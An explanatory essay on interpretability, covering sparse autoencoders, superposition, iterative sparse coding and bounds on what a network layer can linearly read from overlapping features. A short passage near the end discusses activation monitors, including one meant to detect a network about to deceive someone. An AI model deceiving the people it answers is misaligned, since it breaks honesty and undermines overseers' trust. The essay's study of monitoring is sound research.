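# Should features extracted from a neural network be ones the network itself could compute or use?

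## Background: activations, features and extractors

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of this work splits the numbers that a network produces midway through a computation into "features", which are properties of the input such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this is a DNA sequence". Researchers get these features from a separate program called an extractor, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) calls SAEs the standard tool for the job.

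However, an extractor may find a pattern in the activations that no part of the network could detect, or one that the network could detect but never responds to. Researchers disagree about whether to restrict extractors to features the network itself could compute or use. The answer affects how much anyone can trust an explanation of a network based on extracted features.

### Activations and neurons

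A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a list of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from the old ones. An activation is the list that one layer produces at one position for one input. It can be pictured as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model whose main layer has 512 neurons, so each activation there is an arrow in 512 dimensions. A neuron in this layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces any negative result with zero. The last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

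The obvious way to interpret such a layer is one neuron at a time, but this works only for some neurons. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which sets the coordinates apart from other directions in the space and gives some reason to hope that individual neurons can be interpreted. Image-recognition networks do contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. One neuron in the small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

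A network can also register a property for which it has no single neuron. Bricken and colleagues' extractor found a direction in the 512-dimensional space that tracks Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they checked the twenty strongest examples for each neuron, they found Arabic script only once, so someone who inspected only single neurons would have missed the feature. Its direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons.

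### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out the idea on small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show its main points.

Suppose three arrows of length 1, A, B and C, point out from the centre of a page, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for a feature. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their arrows. We read off how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow and setting negative results to zero. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −0.5.

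| Features present | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the arrow A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | an arrow opposite to C | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings are exact because the ReLU removes the interference from the overlap. When two are present, each is read at half its true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

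So the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Then about three inputs in a hundred contain exactly one feature, and about three in ten thousand contain two or more. The network makes an error on roughly one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any feature, but it can represent a third feature that it otherwise had no room for. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

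Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more features when they were sparse (usually absent), in directions that were not all at right angles.

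It is less certain whether large language models do the same. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition in these models as a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example in which a single on-off neuron must help predict the next token. The text can have one of four mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one property and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

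### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation really is a sum of a few arrows out of a large stock, then the extractor has to find the stock and say which arrows went into each sum. Bricken and colleagues write the assumed model as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the activation and b is a constant offset. Each d_i is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature in this activation. The full set of directions is the dictionary, which normally has more entries than the space has dimensions. The list of strengths for one activation is its code, and the number of nonzero entries in the code is its L0. The model is useful only if L0 is small. With more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written as a weighted sum in infinitely many ways, and requiring few active features picks out one of them.

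Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed sparse autoencoders for this purpose in an interim report of December 2022, after they had recovered known directions from synthetic data with one. An SAE is itself a small neural network, with two parts. The encoder computes the code:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

W_e and W_d are weight matrices, and b_e and b_d are biases. The columns of W_d are the directions d_i, so the decoder is the dictionary, and b_d serves as the offset b. Each row of W_e, with its bias and the ReLU, forms an artificial neuron meant to detect one feature.

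Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Penalising L0 directly would be preferable, but L0 jumps from one whole number to the next and is flat in between, so it has no slope for gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn) to follow. The L1 penalty is used instead because it does have a slope.

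The directions must have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the codes any sparser. The penalty pulls strengths below their true values. For a lone feature of true strength 1, the loss is smallest at a strength of 1 − λ/2. Barez and colleagues describe several newer designs that avoid or reduce this shrinkage. A Top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of each code, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged.

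Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's directions. When two features had similar decoder directions, the trained encoder's weights for them were less similar, which made the features easier to distinguish. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another small model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction (1 would mean that they point the same way). So the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction in which the network represents it.

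### Two jobs in one program

An SAE does two jobs, and much of the debate about extractors depends on distinguishing them. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) explicitly separates sparse inference, which finds the code for an activation given a dictionary, from dictionary learning, which finds the dictionary from many activations. An SAE performs sparse inference in a single pass through its encoder, whereas classical sparse coding methods, which are decades older, solve a new optimisation problem for every activation.

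The three arrows show what the difference can amount to. Suppose the activation is the arrow opposite to C. A classical method can search for nonnegative strengths that reproduce this activation with at most two features active, and there is exactly one answer: A and B, each at strength 1. An encoder that takes dot products reports 0.5 for each. Doubling its weights would put this case right and spoil the simpler one, since a lone A would then read 2. In fact no choice of weights and biases lets a one-pass encoder get every one-feature and two-feature case right here, even if a feature that is present always has strength 1. O'Neill and colleagues call the shortfall between the encoder's codes and the best available ones the amortisation gap. (To amortise, in this usage, is to pay the cost of solving the problem once, in training, instead of again for each input.)

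The two jobs affect each other. An SAE's dictionary is trained together with its encoder, and a direction that the encoder detects badly does little to reduce the loss, so a weak encoder can also change the dictionary. But researchers can still change one part and hold the other fixed, for example by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with a search that runs afresh on each activation. A restriction to features "the network could compute" may therefore apply to the encoder, the dictionary, or both.

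Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to the classical methods partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that stronger methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot access.

### Recoverable, accessible and used

That worry assumes that what is in an activation can differ from what the network can get out of it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not the function has anything to do with a network. A procedure recovers the feature if it can compute that number from the activation alone, to within a small error, for every text in some chosen set.

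The widest group is the recoverable features, which some procedure can recover, however long it takes. Accessible features are the recoverable ones whose values a later component of the network could compute from the activation. (Garg and colleagues use "general accessibility" when any procedure may do the decoding, so their term is closer to "recoverable" as defined here.) Used features are the accessible ones whose values the network's later computation depends on.

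Suppose a conductor checks railway tickets by eye. He reads the date and the destination, and puts people off the train if either is wrong. The fare is also printed on the ticket, and he could read it, but he never does because his job doesn't depend on it. The ticket also has a barcode that encodes which machine sold it. A computer can decode the barcode, but the conductor can't. All four facts are recoverable from the ticket. The date, destination and fare are accessible to the conductor, and he uses only the date and destination. If someone fed a year's tickets to a computer and got back a list of "ticket features" with the selling machine at the top, that feature would be a real property of the tickets, but it wouldn't help explain how the conductor decides.

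Later layers of a network take the activation as input, but it is unclear exactly what they could compute from it. A single neuron in the next layer can take a weighted sum, add a bias and apply a ReLU, which is the same computation that one unit of an SAE's encoder performs. In the case of the three arrows, the exact strengths can be recovered, although no single neuron computes them. Several layers in a row can compute much more than one neuron, so whether a feature counts as accessible depends on how much of the remaining network one allows. People who agree that extractors should report only accessible features may therefore still disagree about which features those are.

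Use is easier to define, and one can test for it by intervening. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic-script feature from the activations and let the network finish its computation, it got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. They checked this because an SAE learns from activations alone, so in principle its features might reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in what the network does. The two terms in an ordinary SAE's loss measure only how well it rebuilds the activation and how large the feature strengths are, so its training doesn't take into account what later layers do with the activation. Only the simplicity of its encoder keeps its features close to what the network could compute.

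## The argument for a weak extractor and the objections to it

Bricken and colleagues gave their worry about extractors that are "too strong" only three sentences, in a passage on why they had chosen an SAE. The field has kept repeating it, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still reports it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Finding the sparsest code for an activation exactly is an NP-hard problem. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time once the problem is large.
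2. The network certainly isn't solving an NP-hard problem each time it processes a token, so it must get features out of its activations by some cheaper means.
3. An extractor that improves each code over many rounds (an iterative method) might therefore recover features that the network itself cannot access.
4. An SAE has almost the same structure as the network's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are the layers made of ordinary neurons. It should therefore be about as good as they are at getting features out of superposition.

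If this is right, the simplicity of an SAE's encoder is an advantage, and a better encoder could make the list of features worse. Bricken and colleagues presented this possibility as a concern and gave no example of a feature that an iterative method had found but the network could not access.

Bricken and colleagues also had a separate reason, scale, which they put first. They believed only a very large sample of activations could reveal the features of a model trained on varied text, and found that features became sharper as they added data. Classical methods are hard to run on large samples. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) points out that one of them has to invert a matrix containing the data in every round, and that another updates every column of the dictionary using a matrix decomposition that takes a lot of computation. Bricken and colleagues had also found that the standard methods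 overfitted, meaning they fitted accidents of the sample.

Whether an extraction method scales has nothing to do with what the network can access. A faster algorithm would solve the scaling problem but not the concern that the extractor is too strong. Most researchers could have adopted SAEs just because they need little compute, so the popularity of SAEs is weak evidence that anyone found the argument about access convincing.

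Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, did find this danger important. He discussed it in a 2024 note on replacing SAE encoders, which appeared in the same collection as *Activation Steering with SAEs* by Conmy and Nanda. Smith was concerned about features that the network does not actually use, a larger group than the features it cannot access, which Bricken and colleagues wrote about. He also thought the danger lay mostly in letting a strong method learn the dictionary. If an SAE has already learned the directions and a stronger method only computes the codes, every direction in the dictionary is one that a simple encoder could detect well enough for training to keep it.

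### Hard problems with easy cases

Exact recovery is hard because there are many possible sets of active features, and no known fast method finds the right one for every dictionary and activation. If ten features are active in a dictionary of 4,096, there are more than 10²⁹ possible sets.

However, NP-hardness describes the worst case. Replacing the number of active features with the sum of their strengths, as the L1 penalty does, gives a much easier problem, in which a search cannot get stuck at a false minimum. If the directions in the dictionary are spread out enough, the solution to the easier problem is also the sparsest code. Garg and colleagues cite the classical result that when k out of m features are active, some constant times k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for recovery, as long as the decoding can be nonlinear. For ten active features out of 4,096, k log(m/k) is about 60. The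 layer in the 2023 study has 512 dimensions, so recovery there may well be an easy case. It's hard to be sure, because the classical guarantees require spread-out directions, and Bricken and colleagues also found that the directions of related features cluster together.

Nobody proposes to extract features by solving the NP-hard problem. Bricken and colleagues say that the classical methods either solve a relaxed problem like the one above or search greedily, adding one feature at a time. Smith notes that such approximations work well in practice. An SAE is also trained on the relaxed problem, since its loss contains the L1 penalty. So the hardness of exact recovery doesn't separate the strong extractors from the network, because neither achieves it in general.

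An SAE's encoder performs one step, while an iterative method may perform hundreds in sequence. This is the real difference between them, so the argument should be about whether a network can do anything similar to the additional steps.

### Iterating with layers

It can, at least in principle. A standard iterative method is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Write D for the dictionary, leave out the constant offset, and require strengths to be nonnegative. ISTA starts with a code f of all zeros and repeats the update

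f ← ReLU(f + s Dᵀ(x − Df) − sλ/2)

where s is a step size and λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. The difference x − Df is the part of the activation that the current code fails to explain. Multiplying it by Dᵀ takes its dot product with every direction in the dictionary, so the strength of a feature goes up if more of that feature would help to explain the remainder. The last term lowers every strength by a small amount, and the ReLU sets negative strengths to zero.

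In the first round f is zero, so the update reduces to ReLU(s Dᵀx − sλ/2). Like an SAE's encoder, this applies weights to the activation, adds a bias, and then applies a ReLU. *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS2P)* (2018) describes an autoencoder whose encoder performs one iteration of ISTA, and treats the full algorithm as a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly. An SAE's encoder is like ISTA stopped after one round, except that its weights can be learned more freely.

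The three arrows at 120 degrees show what the later rounds add. With a step size of 1 and no penalty, the strengths of A, B and C are as follows.

| Round | Only A present | A and B present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.875, 0.875, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9375, 0.9375, 0 |

The first round gives the same readings as an encoder that takes dot products. Each later round halves the error when two features are present, and doesn't change the reading when only one is, since that reading is already correct. No one-pass encoder can get both cases right, but four rounds come close.

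Each round is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so one MLP layer could carry it out if it had both the original activation and the current code. In a language model, both could be available because each layer adds its output to a running total instead of overwriting what came before. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun used the same structure in 2010 for learned ISTA, training the weights of a short stack of such layers to approximate codes that the ordinary algorithm needs many more rounds to reach. Learned ISTA is a counterexample to the inference in the original argument because it shows that a network can approximate what an iterative method finds without solving an NP-hard problem.

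This only shows that a network could iterate, and a real one would face obstacles. ISTA as written needs a neuron for every feature in the dictionary, but a layer that holds features in superposition has fewer neurons than features. It could run the correction for only some of them, perhaps those that interfere most with a feature it needs. The network also needs enough remaining layers to iterate, and their number falls from dozens for a feature near the start of a deep network to none for a feature in the last layer.

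So ISTA-style decoding is available to some layers but not others, and a fair limit on an extractor would have to vary accordingly. O'Neill and colleagues treat the one-pass encoder simply as a limitation to overcome, but *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that the practical benefit of iterative encoders depends on the task.

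Training also limits how much a strong extractor can get wrong. A network learns to write features into its activations at the same time as it learns to read them. Writing a feature that no later layer could read would not reduce the loss, so such a feature can be present only as a by-product, for example because the input carried it. The network can rely only on features that its own layers can read, and an extractor stronger than those layers should be able to find them too. But the extractor may also list by-products, or use one to explain part of an activation that came from something else.

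### What reads the activation

The comparison between an SAE and an MLP layer depends on where the activation goes next. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with only one layer of neurons and took activations from that layer's output. After that layer, the model applies a linear map, rescales the result and turns it into a score for each possible next token, so a feature's effect on the scores is approximately linear.

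A linear map cannot remove interference. In the example with three arrows, it still gives B a value of −0.5 when only A is present. The SAE's encoder removes this interference with a ReLU, which makes the encoder stronger than the part of the network that directly receives the activation. If extractors should be no stronger than that part, the SAE's encoder is already too strong. But a purely linear encoder would give almost every feature a nonzero strength on almost every input, which would make its codes useless.

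One could reply that the model applies a nonlinearity at the end, when it converts scores into probabilities. A little interference in the score of an implausible token hardly changes its probability, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's effects on such tokens may not matter. If so, the interference does little harm even though the model never computes which features are present. They also acknowledge that the linear structure makes linear features more likely in this model, and that their results may generalise less well to deeper ones. The comparison with an MLP is better in a deeper model, where later neurons take weighted sums of the activation and apply a nonlinearity.

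Even there, the argument holds only for one feature at a time. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 features, and the layer has 512 neurons. A neuron could compute any one of those features, but a layer of that size could not compute all of them separately at once.

Newer encoders fit the original argument less well. Whether a Top-k encoder activates a feature depends on the values of thousands of other features, whereas a neuron has a fixed threshold and is not affected by other neurons in its layer. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the Top-k design in 2013, partly because other methods did not guarantee a sparse code for every input.

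Some parts of a language model do compare many numbers at once. Attention, which moves information between token positions, compares scores for different positions, and the final step compares scores for different tokens. Neither ranks the features at a single position. The nearest equivalent is the normalisation step, which rescales an activation by its overall size. When many features are present and the activation is large, normalisation shrinks all of them, which has the same effect as raising every neuron's threshold. This is still far from keeping exactly the k strongest features. A JumpReLU encoder is closer to what neurons can do, because each feature has its own fixed threshold and two ReLU neurons can together approximate the jump as closely as one likes. A researcher who takes the restriction seriously therefore has a reason to prefer JumpReLU to Top-k, regardless of how well either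 reconstructs activations.

### Access without use

If an encoder matched the network's neurons perfectly, each feature it reported would be one that a neuron could compute with the right weights, but the network might have no neuron with those weights. In the railway conductor example, an extractor with exactly his eyesight would leave out the barcode but still list the fare. The difference between Smith's wording and the original matters because a weak encoder gives some protection against features that the network cannot access, and none against features that it could access but ignores.

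Bricken and colleagues found further evidence that their features were real by training a second network with the same design on the same text, extracting its features, and matching each feature of the first network to the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between the activity of a feature and that of its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it unlikely that most of the features are accidents of a single training run. But because both networks learned from the same text, a pattern in the text that neither network uses could still appear as a feature in both. Ruling that out requires testing how the feature affects the output.

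### What the features are for

All of this assumes that the purpose of an extractor is to explain the network. Bricken and colleagues list several uses for a good set of features, and these uses have different requirements. Showing how a feature contributed to a particular answer, or changing the network's behaviour by changing the feature's strength, requires a feature that the network uses, but monitoring may require much less.

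If a company wants an alarm that goes off whenever someone asks its language model about building a weapon, it can use any direction in the model's activations that reliably tracks the topic, whether or not later layers respond to that direction. A more powerful extractor would make a better alarm if it found a direction that tracked the topic more reliably.

The case for restricting extractors to features the network uses is stronger when a monitor is meant to detect the network's own conduct than when it is meant to detect the content of the text. If the monitor should detect that the network is about to deceive someone, it matters a great deal whether the feature plays a part in producing the answer. A feature that tracked only whether the text was about deception would respond to spy novels and might miss a dishonest answer about tax law.

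A more general version of the objection is that someone might be content to know which human concepts a network represents without knowing exactly how it represents them. If the extractor reports "red square" where the network represents colour and shape separately, this person has still learned that the network represents red squares, and can find out from later layers how the two descriptions are related.

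But if the exact form doesn't matter, it is unclear why anyone needs an extractor. The raw neurons contain all the information in the activation, with no reconstruction error, and every feature direction is a weighted combination of neurons. One could just as well start from the neurons and use later layers to work out the features. On this view, the whole task is to work out the network's features from its later computations, and an extractor that leaves this for later analysis hasn't done the task.

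This reply arguably goes too far. Neurons are a poor guide to human concepts even though together they leave out no information, as the Arabic-script feature illustrates. An extractor that makes such concepts visible is useful, even if the network divides things up differently. But the reply does show that readability and faithfulness to the network are separate merits. Someone who defends an extractor only because people can understand its features gives up the claim that those features are the network's own.

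Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues recommend one such division of labour in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. If the aim is to discover something about a collection of texts, the network is a measuring instrument, and it hardly matters whether its later layers could read what the extractor finds. Three of the five authors also wrote the paper in which Garg and colleagues define a feature without reference to a network. Strong extractors still call for caution in discovery, because a method that overfits will report patterns that aren't in the texts either. But researchers can check for this on new texts, without considering the network's later computation.

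### Whether a network has one set of features

Requiring an extractor to find "the network's own features" also assumes that a definite set of them exists. Smith questions this assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguishes a weak claim, that directions represent some or many of the features a network uses, from a strong claim, that directions represent all or nearly all of them. He considers the weak claim well supported. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong claim with the assumption that each direction stands for one concept that people can understand in isolation. If this hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely.

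One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single concept. Smith asks whether "dog" is simple or a compound of all the breeds, and whether a network should have a feature for dogs, a feature for greyhounds, or both. The same problem came up in the small language model. With a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. A simple encoder detected both the single feature and the three, so requiring features to be accessible does not determine whether base64 is one feature or three. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

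Smith also doubts that a catalogue of concepts would capture all of a network's computation. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but that variable corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A network might contain similar variables. Some knowledge may not be stored in any variable. When a chess program chooses a move because of a long search through possible continuations, it may have no part that represents the reason for the choice. Smith calls such knowledge tacit, a term borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

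If Smith is right, "report only the network's own features" is not a well-defined instruction, because there may be several equally good lists of features and perhaps no complete one. One can still check whether a later layer could compute the strength of any proposed direction and whether the output depends on it. This more modest requirement does not assume a unique list.

Smith's essay doesn't support the view that use is unimportant either, since he argues that what a feature means depends on how the network uses it, and that this may change with the context. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, he found features that seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of these features seemed to represent something more specific, judging by the inputs that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset. Someone who had looked only at those inputs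 would have given the features the wrong label for their role in the relative clauses.

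## What a network layer can read from overlapping features

The case for a weak extractor assumes that a strong program can recover some features that the network's own layers cannot read from the same activation. Whether such features can exist is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a network represents m features in d dimensions, with at most k of them active at once. The activation x is the sum of the features' directions a_i, each multiplied by the feature's strength f_i. The number of dimensions needed to recover the strengths from x depends on what kind of computation is allowed.

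### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the theory of reconstructing a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the list is the code, and the measurements are the d coordinates of the activation, each a weighted sum of the m strengths in the code.

Reconstruction can work only if different sparse codes produce clearly different activations. The restricted isometry property makes this precise. Write A for the dictionary, so that Af is the activation that the code f produces. The dictionary has the property for sparsity s, with constant δ_s, if

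(1 − δ_s)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Af‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖f‖²

for every code f with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, any s of the directions behave almost as if they were at right angles. The sparsity that matters is 2k, because the difference between two codes with k active features each has up to 2k nonzero entries. If δ_2k is below 1, no such difference produces a zero activation, so no two of these codes share an activation.

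Even when only one code fits, it still has to be found. Emmanuel Candès showed in 2008 that if δ_2k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, this code can be found by solving an easier problem, minimising the sum of the strengths' absolute values (ℓ1 minimisation). This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Any two of the three arrows at 120 degrees give δ₂ = 0.5, so the arrows narrowly fail the condition even for one active feature, but a search still recovers two active features if their strengths are nonnegative.

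Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once d is of order k log(m/k), which gives the classical bound. For a million features with 100 active, k log(m/k) is about 920, using natural logarithms. Another million features would add only about 70.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the activation, so the layer doesn't carry out ℓ1 minimisation in one step. The features it can read depend on how much a weighted sum can recover. Garg and colleagues study this by splitting the linear representation hypothesis, the common view that language models store features linearly, into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the assumption already made here that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a probe vector b_i whose dot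 product with x gives f_i to within an error ε, for every code with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. Researchers have often treated these claims as equivalent.

The probe for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Its reading is the sum of f_j(b_i · a_j) over all features j, so the probe b_i needs a dot product near 1 with its own feature's direction a_i and near 0 with every other feature's direction. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" are 45 degrees apart, a probe at right angles to "happy" can read "cat" perfectly without pointing along it. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and each probe is almost at right angles to its own feature. This requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to 1, each probe has to line up with its own feature. An SAE's encoder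 weights and decoder directions can therefore differ, as Nanda found, without either being wrong.

Their main result is that linear accessibility requires d to be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough. For a million features, the formulas give these values:

| Active features | Nonlinear recovery: k log(m/k) | Linear readout: (k²/log k) log(m/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 |
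| 100 | 920 | 20,000 |

These figures leave out unknown constants, so they show only how the requirements grow. The lower bound also holds only if the permitted error ε is above √5 k^(3/2)/√m. With 10 active features that threshold is 0.07, but with 100 it is 2.2, which is more than any feature's strength. The figure of 20,000 therefore comes from applying the formula to a case the theorem doesn't cover.

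The upper bound comes from choosing every direction at random and using it as its own probe. Once d is of order k² log m/ε², all the dot products between different directions are below ε/k, so k active features cannot shift any reading by more than ε, even if they all push it the same way. With constants included, the construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions for a million features when 100 are active and ε = 0.5. Giving each feature its own neuron would provide the same guarantee with only a million dimensions.

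To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider an m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is b_i · a_j, the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table has rank at most d because all the probes and directions lie in d dimensions. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a table of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal.

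One large entry would mean only one interfering pair, which isn't enough to spoil a reading. So the proof applies Alon's result to every group of m/(4k+1) features, and concludes that each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a graph must have if every large group of points contains a linked pair, then shows that such pairs are very common. Some probe must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features, and at least k of those responses have the same sign. If k features with same-sign responses are the only ones active, the probe gives a reading above ε for a feature that is absent.

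Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove the problem. If a neuron's weighted sum is higher for some text without the feature than for some text with it, no threshold can pick out only the text with the feature, because adding a constant and applying a ReLU never reverse the order of the two sums. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to neurons of this kind, which include the encoder units of an ordinary SAE.

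A threshold helps when the goal is only to tell whether a feature is present. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that when features far outnumber the d dimensions, a linear readout cannot bring its error well below 1/√d, but a threshold can still identify the active features exactly. This works as long as the interference is too small to push a reading across the threshold.

### Interference on a typical input

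The k² in these bounds comes from the worst possible set of active features, which may never occur in real text. To illustrate how different a typical input is, suppose that a million features have random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose also that 100 of them are active, each at strength 1, and that the layer reads every feature with that feature's own direction.

The dot product of two random directions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. An inactive feature's reading is the sum of 100 such dot products, so its variance is k/d and its standard deviation is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. An active feature's reading is 1 plus nearly the same amount of noise. If we count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, an inactive feature causes a false alarm only when its noise exceeds 3.2 standard deviations. This has a probability of about 0.0007, but with 999,900 inactive features,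 we get roughly 700 false alarms in addition to the 100 active features.

A cut-off halfway between 0 and 1 is a bad choice when inactive features far outnumber active ones. Raising it to about 0.72 leaves around two false alarms and four missed features. The table gives the expected errors per input for several numbers of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of interference | Errors with a cut-off of 0.5 | Best cut-off | Errors with the best cut-off |
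|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 12,700 false alarms, 1 miss | 0.96 | 9 false alarms, 43 misses |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 690 false alarms, almost no misses | 0.72 | 2 false alarms, 4 misses |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | almost none | 0.55 | almost none |

With 20,000 dimensions and a cut-off of 0.5, fewer than one input in a million produces an error. But the worst input still produces a large one. For any inactive feature, the 100 features with the most similar directions have an average dot product with it of about 0.028. If exactly those 100 are active, the inactive feature gets a reading of about 2.8, far above the 1 that a lone active feature would get.

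Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns the typical case into a theorem. If the set of active features is fixed before the directions are drawn at random, then

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is enough to keep every reading within ε of its true value, except with probability δ. For a million features with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. The requirement grows with k instead of k² because positive and negative interference partly cancel, so that the total grows only like √k. Vompa also simulated dictionaries of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, and found that a calculation like the one above predicts the failure rate well when failures are rare.

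Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same divide when they ask how many of m features can be active at once in d dimensions. If the feature directions are well spread out, a layer with one ReLU unit per feature can identify almost all sets of active features up to a size of order d/log m. For random Gaussian directions, their guarantee for every active set covers only sizes up to order √(d/log m).

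Real texts probably fall between the two cases. The features of one text tend to be related, and Bricken and colleagues found that related features have similar directions, so their interference won't cancel as it does between random directions. This interference can be useful. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, so each can raise the reading of the other when both are likely to be present. But it causes trouble with unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

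### Where a solver succeeds and a layer fails

Since the worst case is so pessimistic, the important comparison is between a solver and a layer on typical inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, work out how many dimensions a layer with one threshold unit per feature needs when the features are on or off and the directions are random. As k and m become large, the layer gets the whole code right if d is above

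k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))²

and fails if d is below it. ℓ1 minimisation recovers a typical nonnegative code from about 2k log(m/k) dimensions. For the running example, these formulas give about 6,900 dimensions for the layer and 1,840 for the solver. Neither formula is exact at this size, and a correction that Li and colleagues use in their simulations lowers the layer's figure to about 5,000.

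Between roughly 1,840 and 5,000 dimensions, an iterative solver should find the exact code, but a single threshold layer makes at least one error on most inputs. Features can therefore be recoverable but not accessible, if accessible means that one layer can read them. The practical difference is small at 4,096 dimensions, where a layer with the best cut-off makes only about six errors in a million readings, but large at 2,000, where it misses nearly half of the active features.

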